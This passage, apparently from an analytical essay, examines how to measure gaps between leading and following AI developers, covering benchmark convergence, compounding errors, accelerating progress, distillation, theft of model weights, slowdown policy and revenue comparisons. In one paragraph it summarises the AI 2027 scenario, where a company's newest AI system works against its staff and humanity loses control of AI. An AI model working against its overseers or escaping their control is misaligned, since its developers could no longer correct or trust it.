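These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, and V4 Pro may be better at mathematics than at hacking. *NIBench* (2026), a benchmark of brain-imaging analysis, isolates difficulty better, because 19 models attempted the same 56 tasks with and without instructions on how to do the analysis. With the instructions, the best closed model scored 0.994 out of 1 and the best open-weight model 0.845. Without them, the best scores were 0.949 and 0.658, so the gap nearly doubled from 0.149 to 0.291. The open-weight models were ones the researchers ran on their own machines, so the size of the gap is weak evidence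 about the strongest open-weight models.

Harder tasks can also lengthen the lag itself. According to Import AI's *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis’ big policy plan* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models slightly further behind on long simulated attacks than on its 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. A change of scale can't explain this difference, because it doesn't affect lags.

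### A growing budget against a fixed one

The leader and follower in the worked example improve at the same rate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), studies a follower that improves more slowly. It compares a leader that multiplies its training spending by about 3.6 every year with a developer that always spends 1,000 dollars. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so even the fixed budget buys more effective compute each year.

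They measured capability by *loss*, a model's average error in predicting text. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, towards a floor that no model can get below. The leader nears the floor first, and extra spending then lowers its loss very little, while the small developer's loss can still fall a long way. The gap in loss therefore rises to a peak and then shrinks towards zero. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) drew the broader conclusion that even the fastest-growing companies could gain "little to no capability advantage", at least on prominent measures of capability.

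That qualification became the subject of a second paper. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asked which measures behave like loss. They treat a measure as a smooth function P(C) that turns effective compute into performance and never falls as compute rises. The leader's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, with both above 1. A measure is *meek* if

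P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every such a and b and every starting level C₀. Otherwise it is *mighty*. The gap on a mighty measure does not have to widen, since a gap that settles at some constant above zero is enough.

These definitions apply to any follower whose compute grows exponentially but more slowly than the leader's. For a developer on a fixed budget, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves 1.36-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold, while the leader also triples its spending. At those rates, the fixed-budget developer moves along the leader's path at 55 per cent of the leader's speed, so its lag grows by more than five months a year.

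Their first theorem is that every measure with a ceiling is meek. Leader and follower climb the same curve at different speeds. Because the curve never falls and cannot pass its ceiling, both eventually approach the ceiling and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. Any score out of 100 per cent works this way. Two developers' scores on such a test would therefore converge eventually, whether or not the developers were drawing level in other respects.

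### Measures without a ceiling

A measure that can rise forever is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that P(C) / log log C tends to zero. Otherwise it is mighty. The theorem requires that the measure's slope against log log C eventually move in only one direction.

To see why two logarithms matter, take the first logarithm of each developer's compute:

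log(bᵗC₀) = t log b + log C₀,  log(aᵗC₀) = t log a + log C₀.

The difference between these two lines grows every year, so a measure that rises with log C shows the gap widening. The ECI is approximately such a measure. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, a developer on a fixed budget gains 7.7 and falls another 6.3 points behind each year. But the ratio of the two lines approaches a constant, log b / log a, and taking a second logarithm turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. At the growth rates above, the gap on log log C would settle at about 0.6, and on any measure that grows more slowly still, it would shrink toward zero.

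Hardly any practical measure grows as slowly as log log C, which rises by the same amount when C goes from 10¹² to 10²⁴ operations as when it goes from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸. A plot of such a measure would look almost flat.

A measure can also level off even if its scale has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues note that playing strength in some board games stops rising as a program gets more computation per move, and that the time horizon shows sharply diminishing returns to extra computation per task. When a scale has no ceiling to settle the question, whether the measure is meek therefore depends on how performance responds to compute.

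When a follower's lag is constant, its gap to the leader stays the same on a logarithmic measure such as the ECI. The gap narrows on measures that grow more slowly than log C and widens on measures that grow faster.

### Accuracy and orders of magnitude of error

For many measures with a ceiling, the same results can be used to calculate a closely related measure without one. An accuracy of 99 per cent is one error in 100, and 99.9 per cent is one error in 1,000. Engineers call each tenfold reduction in the error rate another "nine" of reliability, and the number of nines has no limit. On the one-hour tasks in the worked example, the leader goes from failing once in 5 attempts to once in 257, and the follower from once in 2 to once in 65. Their success rates converge, but the follower goes from failing 2.5 times as often as the leader to almost four times as often.

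Fogelson and colleagues connect the number of nines to loss. Suppose that an answer has T tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the part of the loss above the floor. If mistakes are independent, the accuracy of the whole answer is e^(−LT), so the error rate ε is about LT when it is small. Since L falls as A × C^(−α), where A is a constant,

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT).

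The number of nines therefore rises with log C. With the exponent Gundlach and colleagues use, α = 0.155, halving the error rate takes almost 90 times as much compute.

The gap opens slowly because α is so small. If the leader triples its spending every year and the small developer's stays fixed, the small developer's error rate rises by 19 per cent a year relative to the leader's. At that pace, it would take 13.5 years to go from equal error rates to a tenfold difference. The gap on a mighty measure can therefore take many years to become large.

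### Win rates and playing strength

In games, a player of strength s beats an opponent of strength r with probability s / (s + r), which is the formula from the worked example with an opponent in place of the task. Studies of Hex, Connect Four and other games have found that Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of training compute, so strength, which is the exponential of the rating, rises as a power of compute. But the win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100 per cent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a player who only wants to beat humans has no use for a stronger program.

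The win rates converge only if the opponent stays the same. When leader and follower play each other, a leader with four times the strength wins 80 per cent of games however strong both become. If the ratio of strengths keeps growing, as it would against a developer on a fixed budget, the leader's win rate approaches 100 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that tiny differences in loss may decide the outcome in competitive settings. When an attacker and a defender both use AI, how they perform against each other probably matters more than how each performs on a fixed test.

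### Errors per step and the length of a task

Suppose a task has n steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability pⁿ. The longest task it can complete with probability s therefore has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At a success rate of 50 per cent, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step can manage 69 steps, and one with 99.9 per cent can manage 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point multiplies the length of the task by ten.

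*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which derived this formula, also tested how long models can keep going on an easy task. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers, then was given one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns, and larger models generally lasted longer. A test that stopped after the first turn would have missed most of the differences between the models.

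The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant. Sinha and colleagues found that it falls as the task goes on, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. The formula also leaves out models' ability to correct their mistakes, which would let them complete longer tasks.

Recent models show the same compounding on more realistic work. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 tasks for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. Most of the tasks have six consecutive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash about 74 per cent. Over all six segments, their success rates were 47 and 16 per cent. The gap grew from 14 points per segment to 31 points over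 all six, where Claude's success rate was almost three times GLM's.

Not every test that looks long has this effect. Huang and colleagues also audited six existing collections of such tasks. Of the computer-generated tasks that their test model solved, 94 per cent could be finished in three turns or fewer, often because the agent could write all its commands without looking at any results. Errors have few chances to compound on such tasks, so a benchmark made of them can understate the gap on work that requires an agent to keep adjusting.

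Compounding gives a simple reason for the time horizon to grow exponentially. If errors per step fall as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute, and compute has grown exponentially. But compounding does not explain why the horizon has grown so fast. With α = 0.155 and the leader's effective compute growing 11.4-fold a year, it should double about every 22 months, whereas METR's estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months. Developers have probably reduced errors on long tasks in ways that loss on ordinary text does not capture, such as training models to reason and use tools.

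### Two software engineers

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale. If so, which gap matters depends only on the purpose of the comparison. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. The first has to check the agent's code regularly, for example after every few hours' worth of human work, and wants the highest accuracy between checks. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable failure rate.

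Suppose that in the worked example the first engineer checks the code after every hour's worth of work. At the start, the leader's model fails on 30 fewer of every 100 tasks than the follower's. Two years later the difference is about one task in 100, and the follower's model is the better buy if it is much cheaper. The second engineer, if willing to accept a 50% chance of success, can by then hand over 256 hours of work at a time with the leader's model and 64 with the follower's. This engineer has more reason than before to pay for the leader's model.

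The first engineer should lose interest in the leader only if each failure remains equally harmful. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves in a share ε of cases, where the harm from each case grows by a factor r every year as models become more powerful. After t years, the expected harm is proportional to ε × rᵗ. If the share halves every year while the harm per case triples, expected harm rises by 50 per cent a year even as the model's safety score approaches 100 per cent.

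The same distinction applies to dangerous capabilities. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the main steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger. Small developers will eventually reach that threshold if their effective compute keeps growing, so restricting a country's access to chips can only delay this. But the number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no obvious ceiling, so the same restrictions could preserve a lasting gap in that number.

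### How long convergence takes

Eventual convergence may come too late to matter. Fogelson and colleagues projected the time horizons of the leader and of a small developer that never spends more than GPT-4 cost. Their projection starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and uses METR's older doubling time of seven months. With the constants in their published code, the gap on one-hour tasks is widest in late 2026, at about 34 points, and falls below 5 points only around the start of 2032. The gap on four-hour tasks peaks at 47 points around the start of 2028. By 2032 the leader's horizon would be more than 3,000 hours and the small developer's about 30 hours.

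Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. A doubling time of four months would bring the dates forward. But any such gap rises before it falls, because two developers who start and end level on a meek measure must be furthest apart somewhere in between. A gap that is widening today is therefore not evidence that a measure is mighty.

For loss, Gundlach and colleagues give the date of the peak. If hardware improves by a factor g_h each year, algorithms by g_a and the leader's spending by g_i, the gap peaks

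t = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i)

years after the small developer's budget was enough to train a leading model. Their main estimates give just over three years. With an older estimate of α, 0.057 instead of 0.155, they put the peak at about ten years, so a modest disagreement about scaling laws can move the turning point by most of a decade.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from actual models. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the gap to the best model has shrunk quickly. When they grouped models by size, as a rough guide to training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive. Their convergence result is for models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models by trial and error and on material that models generate, and the researchers are unsure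 whether the result extends to these methods.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures are meek even if spending grows more slowly and compute rises only as a power of time, tᵇ for the leader and tᵃ for the follower. Convergence then takes longer.

### Gains that followers do not share

A developer on a fixed budget can catch up only through improvements that reach everyone. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to test how far developers share such gains. Shared progress in algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given score on the MMLU-Pro test by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. That is somewhat faster than the rate Fogelson and colleagues assume.

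Private advantages were also large among smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each unit of compute as others. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance, so secret methods explain little of the leaders' position in these data. This supports the assumption that gains are shared, but the data end only six months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and developers may have kept more of their later methods secret.

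The timing depends heavily on this assumption. If no algorithmic progress reached the small developer, it would improve only through better chips, at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed instead of 55. In the projection from METR's data, the gap on one-hour tasks would then stay above 5 points until about 2061. Fogelson and colleagues are right that the two would still converge eventually, but that forecast is of little use to a government deciding on export controls.

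The framework does not cover winner-takes-all contests, because the reward is not a smooth function of one developer's compute. It depends on both developers' scores, and a tiny improvement can move it from one to the other. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader in the worked example wins in month 24, when it is 1 point ahead, just as it did in month 0, when it was 30 points ahead. The size of the gap can still matter when chance affects the scores. If the government tested both models in month 24 on ten one-hour tasks, both would complete all ten about 82 per cent of the time, and the contract would probably go to the cheaper one.

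## What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

If the doubling time of AI capability is constant, a follower that stays six months behind always trails by the same ratio. But METR's and Epoch AI's measurements suggest that progress has sped up since 2024, and some developers expect it to speed up further as AI systems do more of the work of building new ones. If it does, the same six-month lag would mean an increasingly large ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's.

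### A constant lag on an accelerating curve

The simplest formula for growth of this kind is

C = K / r,

where K is a constant and r is the time left before the formula diverges, meaning that its value goes to infinity. Capability doubles each time r halves. With 24 months left, the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that takes six, and the one after that three. Mathematicians call this *hyperbolic* growth.

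A follower with a lag of L is where the leader was when it had r + L left, so its capability is K / (r + L). Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

ratio = (r + L) / r = 1 + L/r.

| Time left (r) | Ratio at a lag of 6 months | Ratio at a lag of 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 month | 7 | 3 |

If a follower stays six months behind, the ratio grows from 1.25 to 7. Even if the follower cut its lag from six months to two over the same period, the ratio would still rise from 1.25 to 3.

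These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before r reaches zero. Nobody knows which value of r, if any, describes AI today.

The exponential formula 2^(L/T) can greatly overstate the capability ratio on such a curve. With six months left, capability is growing at a rate that would double it every 4.2 months if the rate stayed constant. The formula therefore gives a ratio of 2.7 for a six-month lag, but the true ratio is 2 because growth was slower during those six months. With one month left, the formula gives a ratio of about 400 for the same lag, when the true ratio is 7.

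The ratio can rise even if progress isn't hyperbolic. If the doubling time fell from four months to two and then stayed there, the ratio at a six-month lag would go from 2.8 to 8.

### Lags and the length of a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a small lead could become decisive. He compares the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started, whereas several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it lasts decades. A takeoff of months or years could go either way. Bostrom worries that a project that finishes alone might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate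 the world.

Bostrom estimated the lag by looking at earlier technology races, in which the runner-up usually followed within a few months to a few years. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. He doubted that spying would remove such lags entirely, because a rival that discovers a better method may still need many months to switch to it.

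The hyperbolic formula compares the lag with r instead of with the length of the takeoff. The two projects are nearly equal when r is much longer than the lag, and the leader is far ahead when r is much shorter. Most recent estimates put Chinese models six or seven months behind, a lag that would therefore be decisive only if the takeoff lasted about that long or less.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives figures for such a race. In mid-2026, a fictional Chinese company called DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain. China then steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, and by the autumn of 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind. But by then OpenBrain's AI systems are making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lag amounts to almost nine years of progress at the old pace,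 far more than DeepCent had to catch up on when it was six months behind.

The lead also determines how the story ends. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and the company has to decide whether a two-month lead leaves time to stop. In one ending, it carries on because DeepCent is close behind, and humanity loses control of AI. In the other, the American government pools computing power from several companies, which gives OpenBrain enough of an advantage to slow down and build a safer system. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, expects the United States to keep its lead in computing power through 2027 even if it enforces chip sanctions badly and China pools almost all its chips.

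Both arguments assume that the leader can turn better AI into power before the follower catches up. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should stop mattering. This gap in the argument is serious because a nine-year lead in algorithms does not come with nine years' worth of factories. A follower two months behind might therefore catch up in software before the leader had built much with it.

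### The feedback loop in AI research

Whether progress could accelerate like this depends on how strongly advances in AI speed up further AI research. Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which can then help researchers find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of this loop with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which discovery speeds up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. The elasticity also determines what happens to a follower with a constant lag.

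| Elasticity | Growth with fixed staff and chips | Ratio at a constant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Slower than exponential | Falls towards 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Exponential | Stays the same |
| Above 1 | Faster than exponential | Rises |

Cunningham and colleagues call growth in the bottom row a *self-sustaining acceleration*. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as K/r does. An elasticity of exactly 2 produces that formula.

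In practice, staff and chips have both been growing roughly threefold a year, which can keep progress exponential even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. So past exponential growth is not evidence that the elasticity is already 1.

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

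The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. For the last factor they use 6.5, the number of ECI points a developer gains by multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7). For the product to exceed 1, the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

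They estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent per ECI point, based on a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. To meet the condition, the gain over those 16 points would have to be about tenfold.

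Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It is the engineers' own estimate, and speeding up their tasks speeds up research by less, because research also requires experiments that take time to run on chips. In METR's survey, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

The 15 per cent threshold could also be wrong. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a figure that comes from a study of only the first stage of training. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list for the whole process is tenfold a year. If that is correct and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below their estimate of the actual gain. This is poor evidence that the acceleration has begun, because it combines the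 highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity figure that is probably inflated, but it means we can't be confident that the acceleration hasn't begun.

The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the loop appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors.

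Amodei could be right about this even if the loop can't sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself eventually doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, and the rate then stays at that level. If the lag stayed constant, the ratio between leader and follower would rise during the transition and then level off.

A self-sustaining acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that AI speeds up work on the code that runs models on chips but not the other parts of training. If that code already gets 50 per cent of the chips' possible performance, it can improve only twofold before the other parts hold progress back. The leader would reach that limit first. A follower on the same path would accelerate a few months later, and the ratio between them would shrink again. The leader may therefore have no longer than the lag itself to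 use the advantage it gains from a temporary acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also think progress is more likely to speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A leader's advantage in those fields could then become very large while its advantage in, say, running a company barely changed.

### Why followers stay close

The formula 1 + L/r treats the lag as fixed, but followers can shorten it by copying. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Leaders now spend more than half their compute on training by trial and error, and a follower can acquire the resulting skills with much less compute through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. When DeepSeek trained a small model on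 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. (If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 16-fold increase does take just over 13 months.) The institute estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months for the Chinese companies.

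Developers that copy the leaders may stay close to them without ever overtaking them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leaders.

Copying also takes time, and the same delay leaves followers further behind when progress accelerates. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new model's innovations on the day of its release would still need a new training run, which might take three months. On the hyperbolic curve, a three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.5 with six months left and by a factor of 4 with one month left. Distillation is delayed further because followers can only distil models they can use,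 and American companies often keep their best models internal for months. They would have more reason to do so during an acceleration, when a model might be worth more for internal research than as a product.

Theft could avoid most of these delays. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, and that American companies are not on track to secure themselves against theft by a state. If China erased the whole lead, the ratio between the two countries' best models would fall to 1 at once, however fast progress had been.

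A thief would still need chips to make the next advance. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that recent algorithmic improvements help most in very large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. When A exceeds T, capability is T², so a follower that steals every algorithm but has a tenth of the compute can train models only a hundredth as capable. Real models are nowhere near this extreme, but to the extent that algorithms help more in larger training runs, stolen ones are worth less to the country with fewer chips.

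### Three uses of a lead

The value of a lead also depends on what the leader uses it for. Some capabilities matter as soon as an AI system has them, and for these a lead is best measured in time. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Mythos was the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and readers should expect any worrying American capability from China about six months later. A hospital would then have six months to repair its software, whether the capability ratio is 1.25 or 7. If progress accelerates, the hospital still has six months for each new capability, but more capabilities arrive in that time. Defenders who can use the leading models may keep up, but those who depend on human staff and yearly budgets probably won't.

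The outcome of a direct contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender who both use AI, depends on their relative strength. Suppose strength is proportional to capability and, as in the games discussed earlier, a side with strength s beats one with strength q with probability s / (s + q). On the hyperbolic curve, a side with a six-month lead then wins 56 per cent of encounters with 24 months left, 67 per cent with six months left and 88 per cent with one month left.

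Even so, 88 per cent may not be enough for a defender. If one successful attack does all the damage, a defender with that win rate has only about a one-in-four chance of stopping ten independent attacks. Running more defenders can compensate for this. Parrack argues that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so it could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

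When the aim is total output, the number of AI systems a country can run matters as much as their quality. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares compute to factory equipment, since a country with few production lines can still make an excellent product but can't make many copies of it. He wrongly predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but his argument about quantity doesn't depend on that. If the models are equally good, Parrack's ninefold American advantage in compute means about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else as China. If three American companies each had to match China's research, the United States would still have 15 times as much left.

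As progress accelerates, the quality of AI systems matters more relative to their quantity. Suppose that each system's output is proportional to its capability and that the leader has nine times the follower's compute and a six-month lead. With 24 months left on the hyperbolic curve, the leader produces 11 times as much as the follower, and losing the six-month lead would reduce this only to nine times. With one month left, the leader produces 63 times as much, and losing the lead would reduce this ratio almost as much as losing the compute advantage.

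Compute ratios, like lags, need careful interpretation. Parrack's ratio of nine compares the United States with China, while the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 compares their leading AI developers. For one leading American company and a Chinese counterpart, Parrack uses a ratio of about 3.5. This advantage makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast, Parrack estimates, because many researchers working at once get in each other's way or wait for the same results. Extra chips therefore help more with running AI systems than with improving them.

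### How far the leader can slow down

Amodei proposes in his essay that AI companies slow down so that safety work can keep up. But he warns, in a passage Qian quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

This treats the lead as a supply of months that developers can use. Amodei also writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. A lead of six or seven months is too short to provide that extra time if Chinese developers continue at full speed. ChinaTalk adds about two months for models that American companies have finished but not released, which still leaves the lead under a year.

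How long American companies can delay the frontier before losing their lead depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half speed. If Chinese developers keep their pace, they catch up after 12 months, by which time the slowdown has delayed the frontier by six months. If they lose a quarter of their speed because there is less to copy, they catch up after 24 months, and the delay is a year. The lower end of Amodei's range might therefore be possible without an agreement with China.

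ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. Parrack goes further and suggests that a steadier pace might lose no time, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian they wanted stricter export controls so that the United States would be further ahead and could slow down more comfortably. Qian infers from current policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible, and Anthropic describes its preferred outcome for 2028 as a "commanding lead".

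Qian argues that without a stated number, "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulation. Evaluations have shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet many people still believe that China is about to win. Qian attributes this belief partly to advantages that matter less than they seem to. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful compute. The reported lead also changes quickly. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recounts how estimates fell from three years or more in 2022 to months in 2025 and, after two Chinese releases in July 2026, seemingly to weeks.

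Qian is right that a policy of slowing down once the lead is large enough needs a number. Nobody has supplied one because the number depends on what the lead is for. To prepare for a dangerous capability, a government needs as many months as it takes to repair software or stockpile medicines, which it can estimate without knowing how fast AI is improving. To stay twice as capable as a rival on the hyperbolic curve, it needs a lead equal to the time left, which falls from 24 months at one point to one month at a later point. To produce more in total, it may need no lead in model quality, provided it keeps its chips.

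*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If such limits held in both the United States and China, a six-month lag would never grow into a sevenfold difference, and it would be safer to use up a modest lead. If they held only in the United States and Chinese developers reached self-sustaining acceleration independently, those developers would eventually overtake an American frontier that was still growing exponentially, however large its initial lead. Amodei's warning is most convincing in that case. But for that to happen, Chinese developers, who might be twice as far behind without copying, would have to accelerate on their own with a fraction of the leader's chips.

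## Logarithmic comparisons of adoption and revenue

People also compare AI developers by number of customers and by revenue. Both measures have a true zero, so ratios are meaningful. But the number of potential customers is limited, and a logarithmic scale becomes misleading as a product approaches that limit.

Many products spread because people copy those who already use them. If p is the share of possible users who have adopted a product, its growth depends both on the users whom others can copy and on the people still left to join:

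dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p),

where r is a constant. The solution is the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons. Dividing both sides by p gives the growth rate, r × (1 − p). While p is small, this is almost exactly r, so the early part of the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. The growth rate has halved by the time half of the possible users have joined. The *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by r every year from beginning to end, so on a log-odds scale the whole curve is straight.

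The next table follows such a curve with r = 1.

| Year | Share of possible users | Points gained in the year | Growth in the year | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | – | – | −4 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 164% | −3 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 151% | −2 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 126% | −1 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 86% | 0 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% | 1 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 20% | 2 |
| 7 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 8% | 3 |

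A linear chart makes the product look negligible in year 1, when its percentage growth is fastest. In year 6, growth has slowed only because few people are left to join, but a logarithmic chart makes it look as if interest is collapsing.

An analyst can calculate log-odds only if the ceiling is known. The share of firms that use AI has a ceiling of 100 per cent, but nobody knows the ceiling for AI revenue. Revenue also depends on how much each customer spends. In a 2006 study of about 115 technologies, the economists Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that diffusion stops looking logistic when the measure includes how intensively people use a technology as well as how many use it. A plain logarithmic scale therefore suits revenue better.

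### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

AI companies usually report a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscription revenue by 12, then adds the two, according to a Reuters column quoted in Willison (2026).

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1bn | $6bn (for 2024) | Company statements |
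| End of 2025 | about $9bn | over $20bn | Company statements |
| Early April 2026 | over $30bn | about $24bn ($2bn a month) | Company statements |
| End of July 2026 | over $65bn | – | Unnamed sources |
| End of September 2026 | – | almost $50bn | Unnamed source |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81bn | – | Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator |
| End of November 2026 | – | $50bn | Unnamed sources |

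During 2025 Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold and OpenAI's grew a little over threefold, which cut the ratio of OpenAI's run rate to Anthropic's from 6 to 2.2. On a logarithmic chart the two lines were converging, and at those growth rates they would meet around October 2026. On a linear chart they were diverging, because Anthropic added $8 billion and OpenAI added about $14 billion. The difference grew from $5 billion to $11 billion, and extending the linear trends would have implied that Anthropic would never catch up.

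Epoch AI made a similar projection from the date when each company first reported $1 billion. It estimated that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, and that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because such growth often slows as companies get larger, and noted that Anthropic had grown only sevenfold a year since July 2025. At that rate, starting from the year-end figures, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in early 2027. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic passing OpenAI within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome.

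It took about four months. Muppidi reported in April that Anthropic's run rate had risen from $19 billion to more than $30 billion in about a month, close to the $32 billion the company had projected for the end of the year. Anthropic passed OpenAI slightly later in quarterly revenue, which is not extrapolated from a single good month. It took in just under $5 billion in the first quarter, against OpenAI's $5.7 billion. In the second quarter, it took in $11.5 billion against OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

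However, the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, and OpenAI does not. These sales accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Reuters' source said OpenAI first told investors that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, then gave a figure of almost $50 billion. According to the source, the figures differed mainly because OpenAI had tried to match Anthropic's method in the first one. If Anthropic grew steadily between July and October, its run rate at the end of September was about $75 billion, which is 1.5 times OpenAI's lower figure but only about 1.1 times the higher one.

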